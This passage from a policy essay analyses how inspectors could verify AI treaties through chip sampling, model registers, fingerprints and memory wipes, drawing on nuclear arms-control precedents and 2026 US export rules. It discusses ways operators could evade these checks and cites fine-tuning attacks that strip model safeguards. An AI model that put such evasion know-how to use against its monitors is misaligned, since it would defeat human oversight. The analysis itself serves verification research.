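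| Unregistered activity | Chance that one check finds it | Chance that 300 checks find it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of chips, all the time | 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% of chips, all the time | 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 13 of 100,000 chips, all the time | 0.013% | 4% | About 23,000 |
| 1% of chips, 1% of the time | 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

Inspectors can repeat the checks, which is an advantage over an annual balance of chip-hours. A single copy running on 13 of a site's 100,000 chips would be too small to distinguish from the balance's unexplained remainder, but 300 checks a day would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it within 77 days. The imagined attack on electricity companies used 320 chips for 30 days, and the same checks would have a 62 per cent chance of finding it on the first day and a 98 per cent chance by the fourth.

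These figures assume that each check is an independent draw. *Seal, Then Sample* warns that when a batch of requests shares one random sample, the whole batch gets a single set of challenges. A similar problem could arise in a data centre if inspectors save time by choosing 30 racks and checking ten chips in each. If the operator has filled 1 per cent of the racks with the unregistered model, those 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of finding it, compared with 95 per cent for 300 independent checks.

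The checks also have to be unpredictable. An operator who knew which chips inspectors would examine could load the registered model onto only those chips. Like chip accounts, the checks can't detect someone using a registered model for a forbidden purpose, which Cankaya calls the hardest violation to detect.

### Chips outside the sample

Suppose two states each have a million monitored chips, all running registered models, and one state also has 1,000 chips in a warehouse running a forbidden model. Inspectors will find no violation in either state, whether they check 300 of the monitored chips at random or all of them. If they thought beforehand that there was a 20 per cent chance of a hidden site, they should still think so afterwards, because the result would have been the same either way.

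Shavit's proposal therefore requires inspectors to know about every relevant chip. The network gateway for data centres has the same limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which describes the gateway, places preventing undeclared computing "fully outside" its scope.

Fetter and Garwin's argument about the cost of a secret parallel system is much weaker for models. A hidden missile force needs depots, test ranges and trained crews, and must be fairly large to affect the military balance. A hidden model needs a drive, perhaps 13 chips and a few engineers, and doesn't need testing if the state has already tested the registered copy. The register would still keep the hidden model off the state's large declared sites, which limits how many hidden copies the state can run at once.

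Cankaya argues that a state trying to cheat secretly is easier to deter than an open attacker, because it has to evade every check while inspectors need to catch it only once. Cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. This argument holds for monitored chips, but these checks have no chance of detecting a drive in a safe, so with them alone even a large penalty would not deter a state from keeping one.

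### False alarms

An untagged missile is strong evidence of a violation because missiles shouldn't lose their tags by accident. Computers, however, do make errors. Cankaya gives the example of a cosmic ray that flips one bit in memory. If one check in a thousand failed for innocent reasons, 300 checks a day would produce about 110 false alarms a year, and no government would treat each as a breach of the treaty. A state could then explain a real violation as another fault. Fetter and Garwin similarly warned that a state might deliberately cause false alarms shortly before it began moving illegal weapons.

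Inspectors could immediately repeat a failed check and copy the memory involved into a secure building. A single-bit difference from the registered file is almost certainly an error, but a difference in every weight needs an explanation. Cankaya would have both sides agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends in a finding of either error or cheating. Nobody has worked out those steps in detail, and the draft includes a request for advice from readers with experience of nuclear and biological inspections.

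### Updates and derived models

Companies change their models often. The simplest rule is that a developer registers the hash of each new version before running it. Submitting a hash takes almost no time, but any required tests may take weeks, so the treaty would need a faster route for small changes. For a compressed version, the developer could declare the method, and inspectors could apply it to the registered parent and check whether they get the same file. For a fine-tuned version, the register could record the parent and the add-on file separately. If a chip runs both, each file would have to match its entry.

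This rule can't work during training, when the weights change at every step and never match a fixed entry. Inspectors would need to check the sequence of changes by re-running random segments, as in compute accounting. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for checking scientists' claims about training runs, reduces the number of checkpoints that must be stored for this. At the end of every pass through the data, the scientist combines the checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes its root hash. A random draw, made only after the hash is published, selects the segments a verifier will re-run. The scientist keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest, so the drive never holds more than one pass's worth of checkpoints plus those already selected.

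The verifier accepts the re-run if its difference from the original is small relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. *SciCheck* also uses statistical tests, but includes the re-run because statistics alone can't show that anybody performed the computation. Deleting the other checkpoints would also help under a treaty, because each is a usable model that somebody would otherwise have to guard. Inspectors would still depend on the developer to delete them.

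### Watermarks, fingerprints and tests of descent

Inspectors may find an unregistered file on a seized drive or a company's server and want to know where it came from. If it is an exact copy of a registered model, its hash will match the registered one. If somebody has altered it, inspectors will need other evidence.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer adds on purpose. In text, developers usually make the software slightly favour certain words according to a secret key. No single sentence looks odd, but anyone with the key can detect the preference in a long enough passage. The software that chooses the words normally adds this pattern, so a thief who has the weights can run them with other software and leave it out. Text watermarks are more useful against distillation, because researchers have found traces of one model's watermark in another model trained on its output.

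A fingerprint identifies the model itself. One kind is a set of secret prompts that the developer has trained the model to answer in unusual ways. If an unrelated model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the right reply to each prompt, its chance of getting three out of three right is one in a billion. The developer can also use a different set of prompts for the copy at each site, so that a stolen copy can be traced to its site. The developer should commit the prompts to the register before making any accusation, because otherwise the accused state could reasonably suspect that the accuser chose them after examining the file.

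Fingerprints have held up poorly against people trying to defeat them. In 2025 Anshul Nasery and colleagues showed that a hostile host who knows how a scheme works can evade it while keeping the model useful, for example by blocking replies that look like fingerprints. Earlier tests had mostly measured whether fingerprints survived ordinary changes such as further training.

Descent tests need no mark, because they look for similarities that a derived model keeps to its parent. In 2025, Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena compared the outputs of over 600 models to check whether two models agreed more often than unrelated models do. Their test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were derived. These are good results for a test that needs only a model's answers, but the models had at most 4 billion weights, far fewer than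 a frontier model, and their makers had not tried to hide where they came from.

Such a test works best on a file that inspectors already suspect. Suppose it finds 85 per cent of derived models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of unrelated ones. If inspectors ran it on 10,000 models, ten of them derived from a banned model, it would correctly flag eight or nine and wrongly flag about 100.

Work in 2026 has moved towards evidence recorded during training. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a commitment to the weights that, unlike an ordinary hash, is meant to let a later verifier measure how close any checkpoint is to the committed weights, as well as whether the two are identical. It also commits to the training data, so that the verifier can check whether a given passage was used. This could help establish the history of a model whose developer cooperated during training, but a state that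 trained a model in secret would have no reason to make the record.

All these methods need access to a suspect model, or at least to its answers, so inspectors cannot use them to find a copy that a state keeps on a drive. They can help inspectors decide whom to blame once somebody has found a copy, and the prospect of being identified may deter a thief from selling one.

### Why a ledger doesn't make files scarce

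Digital currencies such as bitcoin exist only as data, which can be copied freely, yet nobody can spend the same bitcoin twice. The owner holds a secret key, a short number that authorises payments, and anyone who copies the key can also try to spend the money. A public ledger prevents double spending. Thousands of computers keep and compare this list of all payments, and once it records a payment, they reject any second attempt to spend the same coins.

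The ledger makes coins scarce because a coin has value only if other people accept it, and they check the ledger first. A model is useful whether or not anyone accepts it, so if a ledger recorded that one state owned the only permitted copy, a second copy would still run on any suitable chips. Engineers could design chips that run a model only if it has a valid ledger entry, but the protection would then come from the chips and wouldn't extend to chips without the restriction.

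A ledger does have uses in a register. *SciCheck* publishes its hashes on a ledger, which fixes the order of events. It takes the random draw from the ledger's next block of entries, which nobody knows when the scientist commits. Two rival states could likewise each keep a full copy of the register, so that neither could secretly add an entry or change its date.

### Proofs of erasure

A treaty might require a state to delete a model, or to clear a data centre before inspectors begin monitoring it. A computer's report that it has deleted a file is weak evidence, because its owner controls the software. In a proof of secure erasure, the computer must instead fill its memory with other data. If the new data takes up all the space, nothing else can remain there.

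samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a post by the firm Amodo Design, describes tests of such a method. The inspector sends a short random number, and the computer uses it to calculate a long series of values that fills the memory. The inspector then asks for the values at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. A cheater could keep the old data and recalculate missing values on demand, but the processor in the tests could compute only about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond. The calculation is arranged so that recovering a discarded value takes at least 65,536.

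The tests covered a small Raspberry Pi computer and a server with H200 chips. Scaled up to one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system, the results imply that wiping the working memory would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the tray's 15 terabytes of disk storage as well could take the total over 24 hours, because disks slow down sharply after the first few gigabytes. The longer time is the relevant one for deletion, because the disks could hold 15 copies of a 1-terabyte model.

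Inspectors would have to wipe every connected device at the same time, or the operator could preserve the model by moving it between devices. Network switches also have memory, which samdorey had not yet worked out how to wipe. The software that does the wiping has to occupy part of each system, which samdorey hopes to keep below one gigabyte. That is far too small for a large model, but it could hold a password or a small add-on file.

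Even a perfect wipe erases only the devices included in it, so the inspector would see the same correct answers if the operator had copied the model to another drive the day before.

Verified destruction of fissile material, by contrast, reduces what the state has. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons into reactor fuel, with American monitoring. At about 90 per cent enrichment, this was roughly 18,000 significant quantities. Nobody could be certain how much Russia had left, but it was 500 tonnes less than before. Making the diluted uranium usable in weapons again would have required an enrichment plant.

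Inspectors are also needed to verify the destruction of nuclear material. Fetter, in *A Comprehensive Transparency Regime For Warheads and Fissile Materials*, recalls that Washington and Moscow promised in the early 1990s to withdraw and dismantle certain short-range warheads, but neither could confirm that the other had done so. With enough access, each side could have watched the other dismantle the warheads and measured the plutonium. Inspectors verifying the deletion of an AI model could have full access to every declared machine and still not know whether the state had kept a copy.

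Wiping is more useful at the start of monitoring than at the end of a model's life. If inspectors wipe a whole data centre, including its disks, and then let in only registered models, they know what it holds from that day. Repeating the wipe every few weeks would also remove anything the operator had built up since the last one, such as a model trained secretly in short sessions. Each full wipe would take the site out of service for a day or more unless engineers moved the disks to separate machines, an option samdorey lists as a question for further work.

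## Which treaty obligations can be checked once a model exists

Inspectors can't verify that a state has deleted its last copy of a model. A pessimist could extend that finding to AI treaties in general:

1. To prevent serious harm, a treaty has to limit who possesses dangerous models.
2. Inspectors can verify possession only by accounting for something that nobody can duplicate.
3. Anyone who holds a model's weights can duplicate them.
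4. Therefore, once a dangerous model exists, inspectors can't verify the treaty.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of AI treaties has to show that at least one premise is false or too broad.

### Testing the premises

A stored model harms nobody until somebody runs it. A treaty could therefore let states keep their models and limit what they run, or it could limit training so that more dangerous models never exist. One objection to limiting use is that a state with chips ready could load a stored model in 13 minutes, giving other states almost no warning.

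That reply is strong for some harms and weak for others. The imagined attack on a region's electricity companies took 320 chips for 30 days, and attacking ten regions in the same month would take 3,200. The damage is limited by the number of chips, which inspectors can count. But advice on making a pathogen might take 13 chips and an afternoon, so for that harm possession of the model matters far more than computing capacity. A treaty therefore has to limit possession only for models that could do catastrophic harm on a handful of chips.

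Inspectors do not always need a conserved quantity to detect a violation. A single employee, intercepted message or seized drive could reveal a forbidden model, just as a single sighting could reveal a banned missile.

However, this kind of evidence is much better at proving that a copy exists than at showing that none does. Suppose other governments suspect with probability p that a state has kept a hidden copy, and a copy that exists has a chance d of coming to light each year. After n years without a discovery, their suspicion should fall to

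p(1 − d)ⁿ / (p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p)

If the initial suspicion p is 20 per cent and the annual chance of discovery d is 10 per cent, ten years without a discovery reduce the suspicion only to 8 per cent. A hidden missile force needs bases, crews and tests, so its chance of discovery might be 50 per cent a year. Ten years without a discovery would then bring the suspicion below 0.1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they support a weaker version of the premise. Without a balance or something equally revealing, inspectors may catch a violator but can do little to clear an honest state.

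People can copy a model's weights, so models are not conserved the way nuclear material is. The best objection is that a monitored boundary around a model could make it behave as if it were conserved. That may be true of some future model, but it is not true of models that companies have already copied between their data centres.

Inspectors therefore cannot check compliance for a model that a state has held outside a monitored boundary and that could do great harm on a few chips. For other models, whether inspectors can check compliance depends on what the treaty requires.

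### Five obligations compared

| Obligation | Evidence available | Likely violation | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new training above a limit | Chip accounts, re-runs of declared work, satellite images, interviews | A secret run on undeclared chips | Medium-sized runs, and small runs that better methods have made more capable |
| Limits on running models | Chip accounts, random checks against a register | A hidden copy on a few chips, or a permitted model used for a forbidden purpose | Any harm that needs only a few chips |
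| No transfer to others | Meters on network links, searches at gates, the recipient's later behaviour | An official hands over a drive | Very large, unless other states help to control the boundary |
| No possession | Whistleblowers, intelligence, seized drives | A copy in a safe | Large, and slow to shrink |
| Deletion | Wipes of declared machines, staff testimony | A copy made before the wipe | The same as for possession |

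A violation is easier to detect if it lasts a long time and ties up scarce resources. A secret training run near the frontier needs thousands of chips for months, and inspectors have a new chance to find it every week. Older models weaken the rule against such runs only if their holders can keep training them without limit, so the rule also has to cover further training.

A forbidden model needs chips for as long as it runs, but the violator can use very few of them or stop whenever inspectors seem close. A register would at least keep the model off the large declared sites.

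Transferring a model may take minutes and leaves the sender's holdings unchanged. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a partial precedent. Article I forbids the recognised nuclear-weapon states to give nuclear weapons to anyone, and the IAEA has no system for verifying compliance. States accepted this partly because governments with nuclear weapons rarely want others to have them. A government with a frontier model may also be reluctant to share it, but Horowitz and Kahn point out that companies have a commercial incentive to make their models widely available. Publishing the weights is the one transfer that inspectors would be very unlikely to miss, and it cannot be reversed.

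A duty to delete a model is a promise not to possess it after a certain date, so it leaves the same doubt as a ban on possession. Deletion would still remove the model from commercial products and cut off most of the staff who worked with it. An employee who found a remaining copy would also know that the state was in breach. Negotiators could combine a duty to delete with limits on running models, and accept that inspectors would verify only the limits.

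### Act before training, or control use

Some advocates would concentrate on the period before a dangerous model exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that frontier training is physical, scarce and expensive enough for international governance to focus on 5 to 10 of the biggest companies. It also notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers worldwide. By comparison, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which governments coordinate their nuclear exports, controls dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59.

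The case for acting early is strong because early action avoids the problem of copies altogether. But it depends on governments moving in time and on the supply chain staying concentrated. Horowitz and Kahn expect that Chinese companies could eventually replicate the supply chain, and they cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. In June 2026 the American government judged two finished models dangerous enough to restrict, so it may already be too late to act early on some abilities. A limit on training could still prevent more dangerous models.

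Other proposals would let models exist and control what states do with their computers. *If you can't trust then verify*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a possible agreement that permits some uses of each side's computers and forbids others. The post's precedent is the inspection of missile factories. For two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian plant X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile and could ignore anything smaller, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

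Chip accounting also ignores small-scale computing, so it suits large training runs and large deployments but not a model that needs 13 chips. Martin and Kelly (2026) say in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that independent auditors can verify constraints on both the development and the deployment of frontier AI. That is most plausible for companies that admit the auditors and much less plausible for a state running a hidden copy.

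### Confine weights, or drop the nuclear model

Unlike the other responses, confinement could stop a copy from being made. Companies already want to protect their weights from thieves, so they would pay for much of the security themselves. Confinement would also let inspectors verify compliance with a duty not to transfer a model, which they otherwise have little means of doing. But the company would have to train and serve the model in buildings that foreign inspectors help to control. That burden makes confinement a reasonable demand for a few exceptionally dangerous new models, but unrealistic if applied to all commercial models.

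Horowitz and Kahn would drop the nuclear model, partly because AI has no counterpart to plutonium. They point out that AI is useful across the whole economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. They also argue that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even a crude weapon transforms its position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They would instead build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration.

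Panda and LaRoche argue in their *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval Politika published in Russian, that admirers of the nuclear order give its institutions too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their weapons programmes under intense American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland did so because of the cost. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built weapons anyway. If outside pressure and cost were the main limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, a new inspectorate would reproduce a less important part of the system.

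This history is a good reason not to expect an "IAEA for AI" to stop a determined government. But inspections are also meant to reassure other states that a government is keeping its promise, as they did in South Africa. Standards bodies can make AI products safer, but they couldn't tell Washington whether Beijing was secretly training a model above an agreed limit, or tell Beijing whether Washington was.

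If Horowitz and Kahn are right about gradual value, a state gains little from hiding a few copies of a model that its rivals also have, so a treaty can tolerate some doubt about copies. They allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could give its creator a lasting advantage. In that case a single hidden copy could matter a great deal, and the pessimistic argument would be strongest.

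### How much certainty is enough

Pessimists who conclude that verification fails may mean only that inspectors can't be certain, which has also been true of nuclear agreements. American arms control officials required less than certainty. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated with the Soviet Union, told the US Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of it.

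Panda and McKeon similarly urge people working on AI verification to avoid worst-case thinking. They acknowledge that this is hard, because fear of a surprise Soviet attack never fully left American planning. In an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, Daley asked whether detection under a proposed AI agreement would come soon enough to be useful. Daley's hypothetical treaty would warn each side of the other's large training runs but would not cap anyone's abilities. Such a warning is a weaker bargain than a cap, but both sides might accept it if neither expects a lead to last.

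How much a hidden copy matters depends partly on what the treaty makes the other side give up. If two states each lawfully run the same model on a million chips, and one also runs it on 1,000 hidden chips, that state increases its capacity by 0.1 per cent. If both states had instead promised to delete the model, those 1,000 chips would be the only ones running it. Similarly, a rival's ten hidden warheads would matter much less to a state with 1,500 of its own than to one that had given up all of its warheads. A treaty that requires deletion therefore needs much better verification than one that limits use.

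Nitze's standard doesn't help when a few chips are enough for a disaster, because even the smallest violation is then significant and a response may come too late. Daley argues that better monitoring can also make an agreement harder to reach, because even a narrow report on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how fast a state could mobilise its computing. A rival could also store the reports and learn more from them later with better AI. Daley would design each monitoring system to report only whether the parties are complying, but calls it conjecture whether anyone could do this against a state.

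Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system that has the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. This is good advice for chips, since a site that inspectors overlook this year will still hold chips when they find it next year. But closing a gap in the boundary around a model, even an hour later, won't bring back a copy that has already left.

### Models that anyone can download

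In the extreme case of an open-weight model, inspectors can identify the model exactly, record its hash and test it as much as they like, but they can't list everyone who holds a copy or get the copies back. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints.

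Three of the five obligations, the bans on transfer and possession and the duty to delete, have little meaning for a published model. Governments could still limit its use at large monitored sites and forbid large training runs that start from it. They could also agree to test future models before publication, while each model still has a single holder.

Limits on further training would miss some of the most dangerous changes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. This worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Closed models therefore share this weakness when the developer offers fine-tuning, but the developer can withdraw the service or check what customers do with it.

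Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative would push users towards channels that nobody audits. The evidence for this is indirect. For example, American authorities dismantled a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that people evade chip controls, but it is weaker evidence of what users would do if developers stopped publishing weights. Gomes also warns that restriction would hurt poorer countries, which can't train their own models.

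Gomes proposes instead to leave the weights in circulation and build checks into the chips. Inspectors can count chips, but existing chips lack the features these checks need, and people already run compressed open-weight models on consumer hardware. The checks would therefore cover large deployments of open-weight models first, and private use on home computers last, if ever.

### What governments tried in 2026

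The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export classification for certain model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models or provide them to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Fable 5 had been released to the public that week, while Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5, a more advanced version, because of fears about hacking. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, the company said the order didn't specify the security concern and called the matter a misunderstanding.

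The facts behind the order remain disputed. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that officials acted after Amazon told them about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) warned three days after the order that almost everything on the public record was second-hand. One single-source report said officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it.

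Anthropic could comply the same day because users reached the models through servers it controlled. The government didn't need to know how many copies of the weights existed or where they were. If Anthropic had published the weights, every downloaded copy would have kept working after it switched off its servers. The episode is therefore some evidence that a government can enforce limits on running a model when one cooperative company holds it, but it provides no evidence about a state that wants to hide a copy.

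Lawyers doubted that export law suited the task. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the department cited its powers to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence user. The analysis describes it as new for the department to treat a model as a controlled item in its own right and access to one as an export. Hoefer asks whether the thing exported is the weights, the act of inference or the ability itself. Reddie notes that the weights stayed in the United States while companies sold the models' abilities worldwide.

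These distinctions would determine what treaty inspectors have to look for. A rule on access would be easier to check than a rule on weights, because inspectors can often observe services but can rarely trace weight files.

On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter didn't mention Fable 5.

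In November the government moved further towards controlling computing capacity when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and formally removed the export classification for model weights. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule treats linked data centres as one.

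WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a significant policy shift. The bureau had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the threshold equals roughly 758 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that many chips would complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days. They could also run 58 copies of a 1-terabyte model at once. The threshold is low compared with the clusters that frontier developers use, which suits a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy, but it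 would do little to stop anyone from running a copied model.

All these measures are national, and a government enforcing its own law against companies has powers that treaty inspectors would lack. Much less has happened between Washington and Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the aims of the two countries' new dialogue on AI include sharing good practice in testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, neither of which would require inspectors to count anything.
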